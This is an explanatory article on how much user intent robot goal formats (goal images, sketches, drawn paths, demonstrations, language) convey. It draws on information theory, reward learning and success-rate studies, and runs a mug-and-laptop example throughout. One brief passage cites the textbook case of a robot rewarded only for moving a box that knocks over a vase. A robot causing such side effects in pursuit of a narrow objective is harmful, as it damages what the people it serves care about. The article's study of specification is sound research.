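# Measuring how much user intent different robot goal formats convey

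## What do goal images, sketches, trajectories, demonstrations and language each tell a robot?

A robot goal format is the medium a person uses to give a robot a goal. Research on robot arms uses five main formats: goal images (photographs of the finished scene), goal sketches (drawings of that scene), trajectory sketches (lines drawn over a camera picture to show where the gripper should travel), demonstrations (recordings of someone doing the task), and ordinary language. A specification is a single instance of a format, such as one drawing or one sentence. It usually conveys only part of the user's intent, which is everything the user wants from the task.

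### How a robot learns to follow a goal

In robotics, a policy is the program that turns a specification into movement. At each step, it takes recent camera images and the specification as input and outputs the arm's next movement. Formally, it is a probability distribution π(a | o, g) over actions a, given the observations o and the goal g.

Policies of this kind mostly learn by imitation. Operators steer a robot through many tasks by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. Training then adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the operators' actions. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) trained a sketch-following policy on about 80,000 such runs. The training maximised log π(aₜ | g, o₁…oₜ), summed over every step of every run. This is the log-probability of the operator's action at step t, given the goal g and the observations up to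 that step. The method is called behavioural cloning. The survey *Bridging Language and Action* (2023) describes the goal-conditioned version as the same procedure with the goal added to the policy's inputs, so that one policy can serve many tasks. Changing the goal should therefore change the robot's movement even when the scene stays the same.

Many of the larger current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a network already trained on images and text and learn to output robot actions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA on prompts that mix sentences, pictures of the scene a few moments ahead, and labels for the speed and quality of the recorded run.

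A policy can also be obtained without imitation. Some planners use a world model, a network that predicts what the scene will look like after each candidate movement, and pick the movement whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal image. A general-purpose language model can also control a robot, with limited success. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose gripper positions directly, with no robot training for the purpose. It completed 22.48% of trials on average across the simulated RoboDojo benchmark, more than any of the 40 public robot policies on the leaderboard.

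Imitation learning needs a goal for every recorded run, but operators do not record each goal in all five formats. Researchers add the goals afterwards, which is called hindsight relabelling. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019) uses an early version. It cuts a random window out of a recording, then treats the last frame as the goal and the movements leading to it as the correct actions. The goal is known to be reachable because the robot reached it in the recording. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019) relabels single steps of an expert's run with states from later in the same run, which turns one recording into many training examples.

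The other visual formats are made the same way. Sundaresan and colleagues converted the last frame of each run into a line drawing, using a network they had tuned on 500 sketches they drew by hand. In *Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches* (2023), Gu, Kirmani and colleagues made paths by computing the gripper's position at each moment, projecting those positions onto the camera image and joining them with a line. The line's colour encodes time and, in one variant, height. A green circle marks where the gripper closed on something, and a blue one marks where it let go.

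Language goals can be relabelled too, though software has to write the new labels. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used existing AI models to expand 38,000 human-written task labels into 206,000 subtasks and nearly two million commands, some of which contain pixel coordinates.

Relabelling takes little effort, but a relabelled goal records what happened in a run, whether or not anybody wanted it. If the operator nudged a napkin on the way, the moved napkin is in the last frame and so becomes part of the goal. Nothing in the label shows which parts of the frame the operator wanted.

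### End state, means and side constraints

Suppose a user wants a robot to move a mug of coffee to a chosen spot on a table, next to a notebook. A laptop stands between the mug and that spot. The user wants the robot to go around the laptop and keep the mug upright all the way.

That wish has three parts. The end state is how the scene should be when the robot has finished, here with the mug standing at its spot. The means is how the user wants the task done, here by going around the laptop. In other tasks, it might be the grasp or the speed. A side constraint is something the robot must not do or disturb on the way, here tilting the mug.

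Earlier papers use variants of this task. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a robot carries a cup of coffee and a simulated person pushes its arm away from a laptop. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the textbook example of a side constraint, in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

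Whether an instruction specifies a means or a side constraint depends partly on its wording. "Go around the laptop" prescribes a route, while "Never hold coffee over the laptop" rules out some routes and permits many others. An experimenter can test the prohibition by checking whether the robot ever held coffee over the laptop, but testing for a preferred route requires comparing paths. A photograph taken at the end may not show whether the robot followed either instruction. If the robot carried a mug over the keyboard at a steep tilt without spilling, the final picture would look the same as if it had carried the mug with care.

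### The mug task in five formats

A specification underspecifies when it leaves out something the user cares about, and overspecifies when it includes detail the user does not care about. Gu and colleagues consider language underspecified, since many final scenes would satisfy "pick can", and goal images overspecified, since they define a whole configuration of the scene. This is right about the end state, but a specification can have both faults when judged against the user's whole intent. A goal image of the mug, for example, includes details of the final scene that the user does not care about and omits other things the user does care about.

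The photograph shows where the mug should go more precisely than most people could describe it. It also shows the laptop, the notebook, a pen and the afternoon light. The user may not care where the pen is, but the picture specifies its position as precisely as the mug's. *RoboCat* (2023), a study of a goal-image policy, names lighting and the positions of irrelevant objects as reasons why learning from such images is hard. The picture also doesn't specify the route. *PLATO* (2022) states more generally that a policy given only the goal fails to capture the different ways of reaching it. The photograph does imply that the laptop should end up where it started, which gives some protection against the robot pushing it aside but doesn't discourage the robot from passing over it.

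Someone also has to obtain a picture of the finished scene before the robot acts. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounded World Model* that one planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, needs two intermediate pictures as well as the final one for a single pick-and-place task. Intermediate pictures do show part of how to do the task. Ai and colleagues use them for this reason, because the instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the gripper should grasp the handle, and an image can show it.

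With a goal sketch, the user draws the table edge, the notebook and the mug, and can leave out the pen. Sundaresan and colleagues assume that a sketch shows the objects relevant to the task and may omit the rest, which removes much of the accidental detail. But omissions introduce a new ambiguity, because a laptop missing from the drawing may be irrelevant, or the user may have drawn in a hurry. A freehand drawing also need not keep the camera's perspective, so it shows the target spot only approximately. A sketch gives no more information than a photograph about the route or the tilt during the carry.

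For a trajectory sketch, the user draws a line on the camera picture from the mug, around the laptop, to the chosen spot. This is the only drawn format that directly conveys how the robot should reach the goal, and the circle for opening the gripper also specifies the spot. But the line doesn't show depth. From a camera in front of the table, a path behind the laptop and one above it can cover the same pixels, though the path above could spill coffee on the keyboard. Gu and colleagues' height colouring is meant to remove this ambiguity. The problem appears in practice with *MolmoAct* (2025), a VLA that users can steer with a drawn line. The robot often follows the line within the picture but drifts nearer to or further from the camera. The line also traces only the centre of the gripper, not its angle, so it doesn't show that the mug must stay upright, and it includes every unintended wobble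 of the user's hand.

A demonstration holds the most detail of the five formats. Thousands of demonstrations may serve as training data, and a single one may specify what to do now, as in *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* (2022). When the user guides the arm through the mug task once, the recording contains the spot, the route, the speed and the angle of the mug at each instant, but not the reasons for them. The mug went left around the laptop, perhaps because the user wants it kept away from the screen, or perhaps because the user was standing on the left. The end state is also ambiguous. If the notebook has moved by tomorrow, the robot can't tell from the recording whether to put the mug next to the notebook or at the same point on the table.

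*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) expresses this as a formula, using the example of a cup and a laptop. It describes a path τ by features φᵢ, such as distance to the laptop or the angle of the cup, and models the chance that a person demonstrates that path as proportional to exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)). The weight θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i, and βᵢ is how consistently they attended to it while demonstrating, which is difficult when they have several things to control at once. When βᵢ is close to zero, the feature has almost no effect on the formula, whatever θᵢ is. A user who doesn't care about the laptop can then produce the same recordings as one who cares a great deal but was busy keeping the cup level. Merker and colleagues look for such features by their spread across demonstrations, which requires more than one demonstration, and then ask the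 person about them.

In the simulated mug handover in *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a person may want closeness to or distance from the table, the laptop, another person's body and that person's face, and may have a preference about the mug's orientation. The person may also be indifferent to any of these five features. With three settings per feature, there are 242 possible preferences, excluding total indifference. A single curved path past the laptop fits many of them.

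Language is the only one of the five formats in which a user can state a prohibition outright: "Put the mug next to the notebook, go around the laptop and keep it upright." This instruction conveys all three parts of the intent without mentioning the pen. It is less precise about geometry. "Next to" could mean anywhere in a fairly large area of the table, and Sundaresan and colleagues observe that a user who wants precision ends up dictating distances in centimetres. Knauer, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *MOMO*, conclude something similar for an industrial arm that accepts speech, touch and input through a graphical interface: speech suits instructions like "avoid the obstacle", and guiding the arm by hand suits fine adjustment. They base this on watching visitors at a trade fair, with no measured comparison.

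Few people would say the three-part sentence, though. They would say "put the mug by the notebook" and leave the listener to infer the rest. Hwang and colleagues give an even shorter example, "Stay away", which doesn't specify from what. A given specification can therefore convey less intent than its format allows, and an experiment in which the researchers write careful sentences themselves measures what the format allows.

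### From intent to behaviour

Between the wish and the moving arm lie three steps. The user turns intent into a specification, the policy turns the specification into a choice of action, and the arm's movements produce a behaviour in the real scene. Something can go missing at each. (Information theory offers a unit for such losses, the bit.)

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, report figures for more than one of these steps. For the first, they showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks and collected 750 instructions by asking how each person would tell someone else to do each task. They then measured the share of required actions, objects and destinations that the instructions mentioned at all. This share fell from 0.95 for tasks with one manipulation to 0.74 for tasks with three or more, while the average instruction grew only from 9.1 to 15.8 words. The share that people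 named directly, rather than leaving the listener to infer from the scene, fell from 0.89 to 0.27.

These figures understate the loss for a user with a laptop on the table, who cares about the mug's route and tilt. Xu and Wu count only actions, objects and destinations, so "pick up the mug and place it next to the notebook" is scored as complete even though it specifies neither.

At the second step, the specification contains the information but the policy fails to use it. *ForeSay* (Xie, Yin and colleagues, 2026) isolated this failure with a planner that must move a held object into a basket without displacing anything else. The planner succeeded without disturbance in 35.6% of trials when it was given a goal image and compared predicted with desired scenes in its usual way. With the same image and predictions, but with the comparison made in a different feature space and its weight retuned,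 it succeeded in 70.1%. The goal image showed the obstacles in their places, but those on the route covered about 7 of the 256 patches into which the model divides an image, so bumping one barely changed a score averaged over the whole frame.

The third step is physical execution. Xu and Wu gave the VLA π0.5 commands that named every action, object and destination on 120 simulated tasks, and it completed 38.0% of trials. Giving it multi-part commands one piece at a time added no information but raised its success rate, which suggests it had trouble with execution. Zhang and colleagues describe an episode in which GPT-6 Astra knocked over the tower it was building while reaching for the next block, an error that no goal format would obviously have prevented.

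A robot can also get information about the user's intent from the scene or from its training data. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) argues that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot can infer from an intact vase that it should stay intact. Similarly, a policy trained on operators who never tilted a full mug may keep mugs level. This complicates measurement, because a robot told only to "put the mug by the notebook" may deliver it upright even though the sentence did not convey that constraint. To measure what the specification contributed, an experimenter has to change it while keeping the scene the same and see whether the behaviour changes.

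For the mug task, the five formats compare as follows, on the assumption that the policy uses everything in the specification.

| Format | End state: mug at the chosen spot | Means: route around the laptop | Side constraint: mug stays upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal image | Fixed, together with the place of every other visible object | Open | Final pose only |
| Goal sketch | Fixed approximately; undrawn objects open | Open | Final pose only, if the drawing shows it |
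| Trajectory sketch | Release point fixed; rest of the scene open | Fixed within the picture; height open unless colour-coded | Open |
| Demonstration | Shown once; what defines the spot is open | One route shown; whether it matters is open | Shown; whether it matters is open |
| Language | Named; exact position vague | Open unless stated; exact path vague | Open unless stated |

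## How can the intent in a specification be measured?

Information theory measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes. Before the user in the mug task specifies anything, many goals are possible. A specification rules out some of them or makes them less likely. The drop in uncertainty, measured in bits, is the amount of intent the specification conveys.

Entropy is the measure of the uncertainty itself. Let X be the user's intent and p(x) the probability that the user wants x, before any specification arrives. The entropy of X is

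H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

summed over every possible intent. When N intents are equally likely, this comes to log₂ N. That is how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find the right one if each answer halves the list, and one bit is the answer to one such question.

Some uncertainty usually remains after the robot receives a specification S. Write H(X | S) for what remains, averaged over the specifications that users might produce. The difference is the mutual information between intent and specification:

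I(X; S) = H(X) − H(X | S).

It is zero if users would produce the same specifications whatever they wanted, and it can never exceed H(X).

A file's size is a poor measure of how much intent it conveys. A photograph may take up millions of bits, but most of them describe incidental details such as the grain of the table. Size only sets an upper limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a theoretical study of AI systems with imperfect objectives, proves that a message of k bits conveys at most k bits about what its sender wants.

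### Six bits of intent in the mug task

Suppose the table has 16 spots where the mug could go. The robot can carry it around the laptop or over the laptop, and the mug either has to stay upright or doesn't. That makes 16 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible intents. If all are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Four of those bits come from the spot, one from the route and one from whether the mug has to stay upright.

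A goal image fixes the spot but leaves four possible intents, so it conveys 4 of the 6 bits. The instruction "left half, around the laptop" leaves eight spots and both tilt options, which is 16 possible intents or 4 bits of uncertainty, so it conveys 2 bits. A path drawn on an overhead camera image of the table shows the route and the spot, so it conveys 5 bits. A sentence that identifies the exact spot, route and tilt conveys all 6.

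These amounts can't always be added. The photograph and the "left half" instruction together convey 5 bits, the same as the photograph alone, because the photograph already shows which half of the table the user means.

An experimenter can make such a count with real people by assigning the intents at random. *HINT-Blimp* (2026) randomly assigned goals to five participants, who directed a robotic blimp by pushing it, speaking to it or both. In each of a participant's 60 trials, the goal was one of eight equally likely locations, so the participant had 3 bits to convey. When participants could only push, nearly half of the successful trials took a single push, but after an ambiguous first push the participant had to walk to the blimp and correct it. All five reported that, when they could do both, they pushed first to give a rough direction and then spoke to choose among the remaining goals.

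Success rates from such an experiment convert to bits. If the robot identifies the right intent with probability a, and its errors fall evenly on the other n − 1 intents, the information that gets through is

log₂ n + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(n − 1)).

With eight goals, an accuracy of 80% would mean that the specification conveyed 1.7 of the 3 bits, and an accuracy of one in eight would mean that it conveyed none. The result depends on both the specification and its reader, since a better reader might have learned more from the same push.

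### Priors, readers and costly mistakes

The mug task has 6 bits of uncertainty only if all 64 intents are equally likely. If nine in ten users want the mug upright, the uncertainty about tilt falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the same drawn path leaves less than half a bit unresolved. Adding a choice between fast and slow to the original list of intents raises the total from 6 bits to 7 and lowers the goal image's share from 67% to 57%.

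*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines a measure of how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching the person and a robot act. It notes that any such measure depends on a prior, the probabilities the observer assigns to possible goals beforehand. The prior can express the observer's ignorance or reflect how often people have had each goal in the past. For the five goal formats, basing the prior on past frequencies would require a record of what users ask robots to do.

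A trained policy has its own prior over paths. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal effect of a stated preference φ as p(τ | φ) ∝ p_D(τ) p(φ | τ), where p_D(τ) is the probability that the policy would follow path τ without the preference, and p(φ | τ) is how well that path fits the preference. If a policy never carries anything around a laptop, p_D(τ) is zero for all such paths, so "go around the laptop" cannot make it choose one, even though the same words would give a human reader one bit of information.

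Xu and Wu found that a policy can react differently to omissions of equal size. Two kinds of instruction each supplied exactly a third of the required actions, objects and destinations. Instructions that gave the action but not the object or destination lowered π0.5's success rate by 11.1 percentage points compared with a complete command, while those that stated only a wish, such as wanting the objects sorted by colour, lowered it by 15.2 points. Describing things by their position ("the bin on the left") lowered it by only 2.8 points, because the policy could usually identify them from the camera image.

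Some bits also matter more to the user than others. A bit count weights a bit about the mug's tilt the same as one about its position, but the wrong tilt spills coffee, while the wrong position means sliding the mug across the table. Expected loss accounts for this. Let L(x, a) be how bad action a is for a user who wants x. After specification s, the expected loss of a is Σ p(x | s) L(x, a), summed over the intents x that are still possible.

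To see how this can change a ranking, suppose the penalty is 1 point for a wrong spot, 2 for a wrong route, 20 for tilting a mug that had to stay upright, and 1 for keeping a mug upright needlessly, which slows the robot down. The robot guesses at random among the spots and routes that remain possible. The table compares a robot that tilts the mug unless told not to with one that keeps it upright unless told that tilting is allowed.

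| Specification | Bits conveyed | Expected loss, robot that tilts by default | Expected loss, robot that keeps upright by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal image | 4 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| "Left half, around the laptop" | 2 | 10.9 | 1.4 |
| Drawn path | 5 | 10.0 | 0.5 |
| A sentence about tilt alone | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The sentence about tilt conveys the least information, but it is the best of the four for the first robot and the worst for the second. The goal image conveys twice as many bits as the "left half" instruction but leaves the user slightly worse off with either robot. These costs are invented, and an experimenter would have to get real ones from users. One could also judge by the worst case instead of the average. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) does this by defining the information gain of a piece of feedback as the reduction in the largest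 possible error.

How much a designer must specify also depends on how strongly the system optimises its objective. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of bits a designer must convey before a highly capable system that scores only outcomes performs acceptably. The bound grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by roughly the number of safe outcomes needed as fallbacks in case some prove unattainable. They also prove that, under mild conditions, even very few bits can be useful if the system optimises less strongly. The bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others, which is a severe assumption for household tasks. The bound also does not apply to policies that imitate operators, because these do not search for the highest-scoring outcome.

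Finally, mutual information measures how much a robot would learn on average if it knew how people produce their specifications. A robot that is wrong about this can end up worse informed than before. Suppose a user guides the mug around the left of the laptop only because they are standing on that side, and would prefer the route over it. If the robot first gave each route a probability of 50% and now gives the route around 99%, its probability for the preferred route has fallen to 1%, a loss of log₂(0.5/0.01) = 5.6 bits. The same can happen with a goal image if the robot treats the pen's position as part of the goal.

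### Depth lost in a drawn path

*L2D2* (Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2025) develops a formula for what is lost when a three-dimensional path is flattened into a line on a picture. The formula does not require a list of intents. It was developed for a system that learns tasks from paths people draw on camera images.

Take coordinates fixed to the camera, with x running across the picture, y up it and z straight away from the lens. Converting the robot's own coordinates into these takes only a rotation and a shift, so nothing is lost. The camera then places a gripper position (x, y, z) at the pixel

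(f_x · x/z, f_y · y/z),

where f_x and f_y are the focal lengths. Anyone who knows the depth z can undo this step by multiplying by z and dividing by the focal lengths. Without z, every point along the line of sight through that pixel fits equally well. A camera that senses depth doesn't help, since the user still draws a flat line.

The measure compares two errors. Suppose a robot knows x and y at every point and fills in the average depth each time. Its mean squared error is the variance of z. If it had no drawing at all and guessed the average position every time, its error would be the sum of all three variances. The ratio of the first to the second is the share of the variation in position that the drawing loses:

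I_loss = Var(z) / (Var(x) + Var(y) + Var(z)).

If the variances are 4, 3 and 1, with the smallest in the direction of depth, the loss is 1/8, or 12.5%. If the camera instead looks along the direction in which the gripper moves most, the depth variance is 4 and the loss rises to 4/8, or 50%. The total is still 8 because turning the axes doesn't change it.

The best camera direction is therefore the one along which positions vary least, and principal component analysis finds it. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the positions, the variance along any unit vector u is uᵀΣu. The eigenvectors of Σ are three perpendicular directions, and their eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ are the variances along them. No direction has a variance below λ₃, so a camera looking along the third eigenvector has the smallest possible loss, λ₃/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃).

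Mehta and colleagues calculate Σ from positions sampled evenly across the arm's workspace, before anyone has drawn anything. Σ therefore describes the camera and workspace as a whole, and the loss for a particular task can be much higher. For a robot that works in a broad, shallow space above a table, the best view is from overhead, but a straight vertical lift seen from there moves only along the camera's depth axis, so its loss is 100%.

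Mehta and colleagues also train a neural network to turn pixels back into positions in space, and expect it to lose less than the formula indicates. Any such improvement must come from regularities in where the gripper tends to be, so the prior matters here too.

The measure weights every centimetre of error equally. In the mug task, an overhead camera might lose only 12.5% of the variation, but the lost part is the height, which can determine whether the mug clears the laptop screen. The formula also counts x and y as fully known, although recovering them from a pixel requires the missing depth.

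The formula covers only the gripper's position. Users set rotation with sliders and open or close the gripper with buttons, so those parts don't depend on the camera. The formula also doesn't measure what happens to the objects. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a robot that fails to grasp a cube and continues to the basket without it, because nothing in the drawing shows that the cube should move with the gripper. The percentage can rank camera views for a drawing, but it can't compare a drawing with a language instruction, which has no camera angle.

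### A specification as a choice

Comparing formats requires a model that connects each of them to what the user wants. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes one that covers demonstrations, instructions, physical corrections and even switching the robot off. The model represents what the user wants by a reward function r, which scores every possible robot path ξ. It treats whatever the user does as a choice from a set of things the user could have done.

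The model needs two ingredients. The choice set C contains the options, including those that nobody listed aloud. The grounding function ψ translates each option into a robot path, or into a range of paths. The probability that a person with reward function r picks option c is then

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. When an option stands for a range of paths, its average score replaces r(ψ(c)). The number β expresses how reliably the person picks high-scoring options. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the user: P(r | c) is proportional to P(c | r) · P(r).

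For a demonstration, C contains every path the person could have shown, and each path stands for itself. For language, C contains the instructions the person might have given, and ψ spreads probability evenly over the paths that satisfy an instruction. Jeon and colleagues do not cover goal images or drawings, but the method extends to them. For a goal image, C would contain the scenes the user could have shown, and each scene would stand for the paths that end in it.

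How much a robot learns from a demonstration depends on β. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the user minds the mug passing over the laptop. A user who minds scores the route around the laptop as 0 and the route over it as −3. A user who doesn't mind scores the route around as −1, because it is longer, and the route over as 0. The user demonstrates the route around. With β = 1, the recording raises the probability that the user minds to 78%, a gain of 0.24 bits. With β = 3, the same recording raises it to 95%, a gain of 0.73 bits. With β = 0, the robot learns nothing from it.

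The choice set matters just as much. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with a robot that stays where it is, but Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. The robot can infer this only if the instruction to stay still is in C. Similarly, the pen's position in the goal image is evidence of a wish if the robot assumes that the user chose the photograph from every possible arrangement of the table, but not if the options differed only in where the mug stood. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may get an unstated choice set wrong and so infer a worse reward function.

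A user's choice of format can also be evidence of intent. A user who could have sent a photograph but drew a path probably cares about the route. Jeon and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with lava, where a simulated person could either correct the robot's path or switch the robot off. A robot that took account of the unused option learned more about the reward function when the person chose sensibly between the two. When the person chose at random but the robot assumed a sensible choice, the robot's beliefs went badly wrong. Real users may draw a path simply because the tablet is at hand, so this assumption would need checking before relying on it with them.

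Later work has kept the framework. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same equation for demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch, and examines which examples and environments a teacher should select. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of features, and preferences between such descriptions. The two descriptive kinds generally did best when the feedback had no errors, but demonstrations did better in a swimming task.

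So the ranking of formats depended on the task even when a computer supplied flawless feedback. Metz and colleagues also gave the learner about 10,000 items of each kind, so their results are little guide to what a person could provide in an hour.

### Information per unit of effort

Once a model assigns probabilities to a person's possible answers, a robot can estimate, before asking a question, how much it would learn from the answer. This expected information gain is the mutual information between the reward function and the answer. A choice between two paths can yield at most one bit because it has two possible answers, while a demonstration can yield more.

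Jeon and colleagues tried choosing between demonstrations and comparisons in simulated grids, using a related criterion, the number of candidate reward functions that would remain after the answer. Demonstrations narrowed the candidates fastest at the start, and comparisons became more useful later for fine distinctions. Using both led to lower regret (the reward lost by acting on the wrong reward function) than demonstrations alone, and took fewer questions than comparisons alone.

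However, demonstrations take longer to give. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that weighs the information a question should provide against its cost to the user. The system can ask for a demonstration, a correction, a choice between two paths or a verdict of good or bad. It finds the most informative question of each type, divides the expected information gain by the logarithm of the cost, and asks the question with the highest result. In the experiments, a demonstration had a cost of 20, a correction 15, a choice 10 and a verdict 5.

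The logarithm penalizes high-cost questions less than the description "cost-weighted" might suggest. A demonstration costs four times as much as a verdict but needs only log 20 / log 5 = 1.86 times the information to be preferred. If the costs were in minutes, converting them to seconds would lower that factor to 1.24, even though the user's effort would be the same. Dividing the information by the cost itself would avoid this problem and give a rate in bits per minute.

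Fitzgerald and colleagues tested the system in four simulated domains, including landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. When the system ignored costs, it usually asked for one demonstration and then mostly for choices between paths. When it took costs into account, it asked for more verdicts. On average across the domains, it learned more accurate reward functions than systems restricted to one type of question, and its accuracy improved more relative to cost.

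The teacher was a program that knew the true reward function, and Fitzgerald and colleagues chose the costs themselves as examples. They also used the same β for every type of question, though they acknowledge that real errors differ by type. A clumsy demonstration may still be roughly right, while a mistaken verdict is the opposite of what the person meant.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) include real people in a newer study, *Asking Smarter Questions*. They start from demonstrations that cover some features of a task poorly, then ask the user to choose between paths that differ in those features. In simulation, when the robot could ask only a few questions, this method did up to 30.8% better than a standard way of choosing them. In the user study, choosing questions this way and explaining to people which features to look at each improved the learned reward function, and doing both improved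 it more.

Any such trade-off needs a measure of effort as well as of information. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes cognitive load as a direct measure of effort and notes that giving more feedback is more work for the person, but neither cognitive load nor feedback volume is measured in bits. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) includes a method that weighs expected information against the burden of asking, using a scale factor to make the two comparable. Choosing that factor means deciding how much user effort one bit is worth, and in the mug task a bit about spilling coffee is worth more than one about which half of the table to use.

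## Which formats lead to more completed tasks?

Robot studies usually evaluate goal formats by counting completed tasks, and rarely measure them in bits. A success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task as the experimenter defined it, such as lifting an apple off a chair. A sentence and a drawing share no natural unit, but with either one an observer can check whether the robot has the apple.

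### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of goal formats keeps the robot, the scenes and the training data the same and changes only the goal input. Experimenters usually train several copies of one network on the same recorded runs and give each copy a different kind of goal, which hindsight relabelling makes easy. They lay out a scene, run one copy with its sentence or picture, note whether it succeeded, then put the objects back and run the next copy. Most benchmark tables instead compare policies with each other. *MolmoAct2* (2026), for instance, lists success rates for π0.5, OpenVLA and several other policies on eight manipulation tasks, with 50 episodes per task.

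Some newer models don't need a separately trained copy for each goal format. Ai and colleagues randomly left out parts of the prompt while training π0.7, so they can run the same network with or without pictures. Any difference in success then comes from the prompt, not from differences between training runs.

Even with identical training data, a fair baseline needs test tasks that are about equally new in every format. For example, a robot may have been trained on the arm movement for folding a towel but not on the verb "fold", which puts the sentence format at a disadvantage. The experimenters should also prepare every specification with the same care. If they try several drawings and keep the one that works, they should do the same with wordings.

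The test should also show whether the policy uses the goal throughout the run. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLAs that each completed more than 90% of the tasks in a simulated benchmark when the instruction stayed the same. When the instruction changed partway through, the VLAs completed the new task in only 25% to 40% of trials on average. A policy can therefore have a high success rate even if it finishes whatever task it has started, regardless of the instruction.

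### A drawn path against a sentence and a picture

Gu and colleagues made an early comparison of three formats in 2023, using a one-armed mobile robot. Their training data consisted of about 73,000 demonstrations of 542 tasks, all versions of eight skills such as picking up an object or opening a drawer.

RT-Trajectory's policy takes the coloured path as an image stacked with each of the last six camera frames. The image's red channel holds time as a fraction of the whole run. In the version with heights, the green channel holds the gripper's height on a scale from 0 to 1.

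At test time, a person draws the line by dragging the mouse across the current camera image, then clicks to mark where the gripper should close and open. The person can also enter heights at chosen points, and the program interpolates between those heights.

Gu and colleagues compared two versions of RT-Trajectory, with and without heights, against three other policies. RT-1 takes language instructions, and they had adapted its design for RT-Trajectory. A goal-image policy used the same network as RT-Trajectory but took the last frame of a run instead of the path. RT-2 also takes language instructions, but it was trained on questions about internet images as well as the robot data. Because RT-2 differs from the others in more than its goal format, RT-1 is the better baseline for language.

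The seven test tasks did not appear in the training data. Some combined familiar skills, such as standing a can upright and then moving it, while others involved something new, such as a towel or an office chair. The table gives the success rates, with the number of test scenes for each task in brackets.

| Task | Path without heights | Path with heights | Language (RT-1) | Language (RT-2) | Goal image |
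|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place fruit in a container (12) | 75% | 75% | 0% | 33% | 8% |
| Stand an object upright and move it (6) | 33% | 50% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Move an object within a drawer (6) | 67% | 100% | 33% | 0% | 17% |
| Restock a drawer (12) | 92% | 67% | 42% | 17% | 42% |
| Pick an object from a chair (8) | 0% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Fold a towel (4) | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Swivel a chair (10) | 0% | 70% | 17% | 0% | 50% |
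| Overall | 50% | 67% | 17% | 11% | 26% |

Overall, drawn paths did best, followed by goal images and then language, but the order varied by task. On both chair tasks, the goal image beat the path without heights, which never succeeded. Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to pick objects from a chair to the missing height. Adding heights raised success to 38% on that task and to 70% on swivelling a chair. When restocking a drawer, however, the path without heights did better than the path with heights, at 92% against 67%.

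The ranking of language and goal images also varied by task. Of the two language policies, RT-1 did better than the goal-image policy at standing objects upright and at moving them within a drawer, and RT-2 did better than it at placing fruit. All three policies failed every attempt at the towel task.

The samples are small. The towel task has four scenes, so one trial changes its success rate by 25 percentage points, and the difference between 33% and 50% on the upright task is one trial. Gu and colleagues also report 64 trials for each policy, but the scenes they list add up to 58. A rate of 17% can't come from eight or ten trials, so some policies must have had a different number of attempts at the chair tasks. Weighting the goal-image results by the listed scenes gives an overall rate of about 23%, a little below the reported 26%. The large gap between drawn paths and the other formats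 holds despite these problems, but the order of the formats on any single task is uncertain.

The language results are also old. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds in 60% to 80% of trials on new tasks, or on known tasks with a robot that has never done them. Their robots and tasks were different, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the older ones, but RT-1's 17% is no longer a good indication of what a policy can do when its goal is given as a sentence.

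### Stating a goal and supplying a plan

A drawn path could produce these results without conveying more of what the user wants. Suppose a robot fails at the mug task when the user says "put the mug by the notebook" and succeeds when the user draws a line. The line may have clarified where the mug should go, or the spot may already have been clear and the line supplied a movement that the policy couldn't produce from the sentence.

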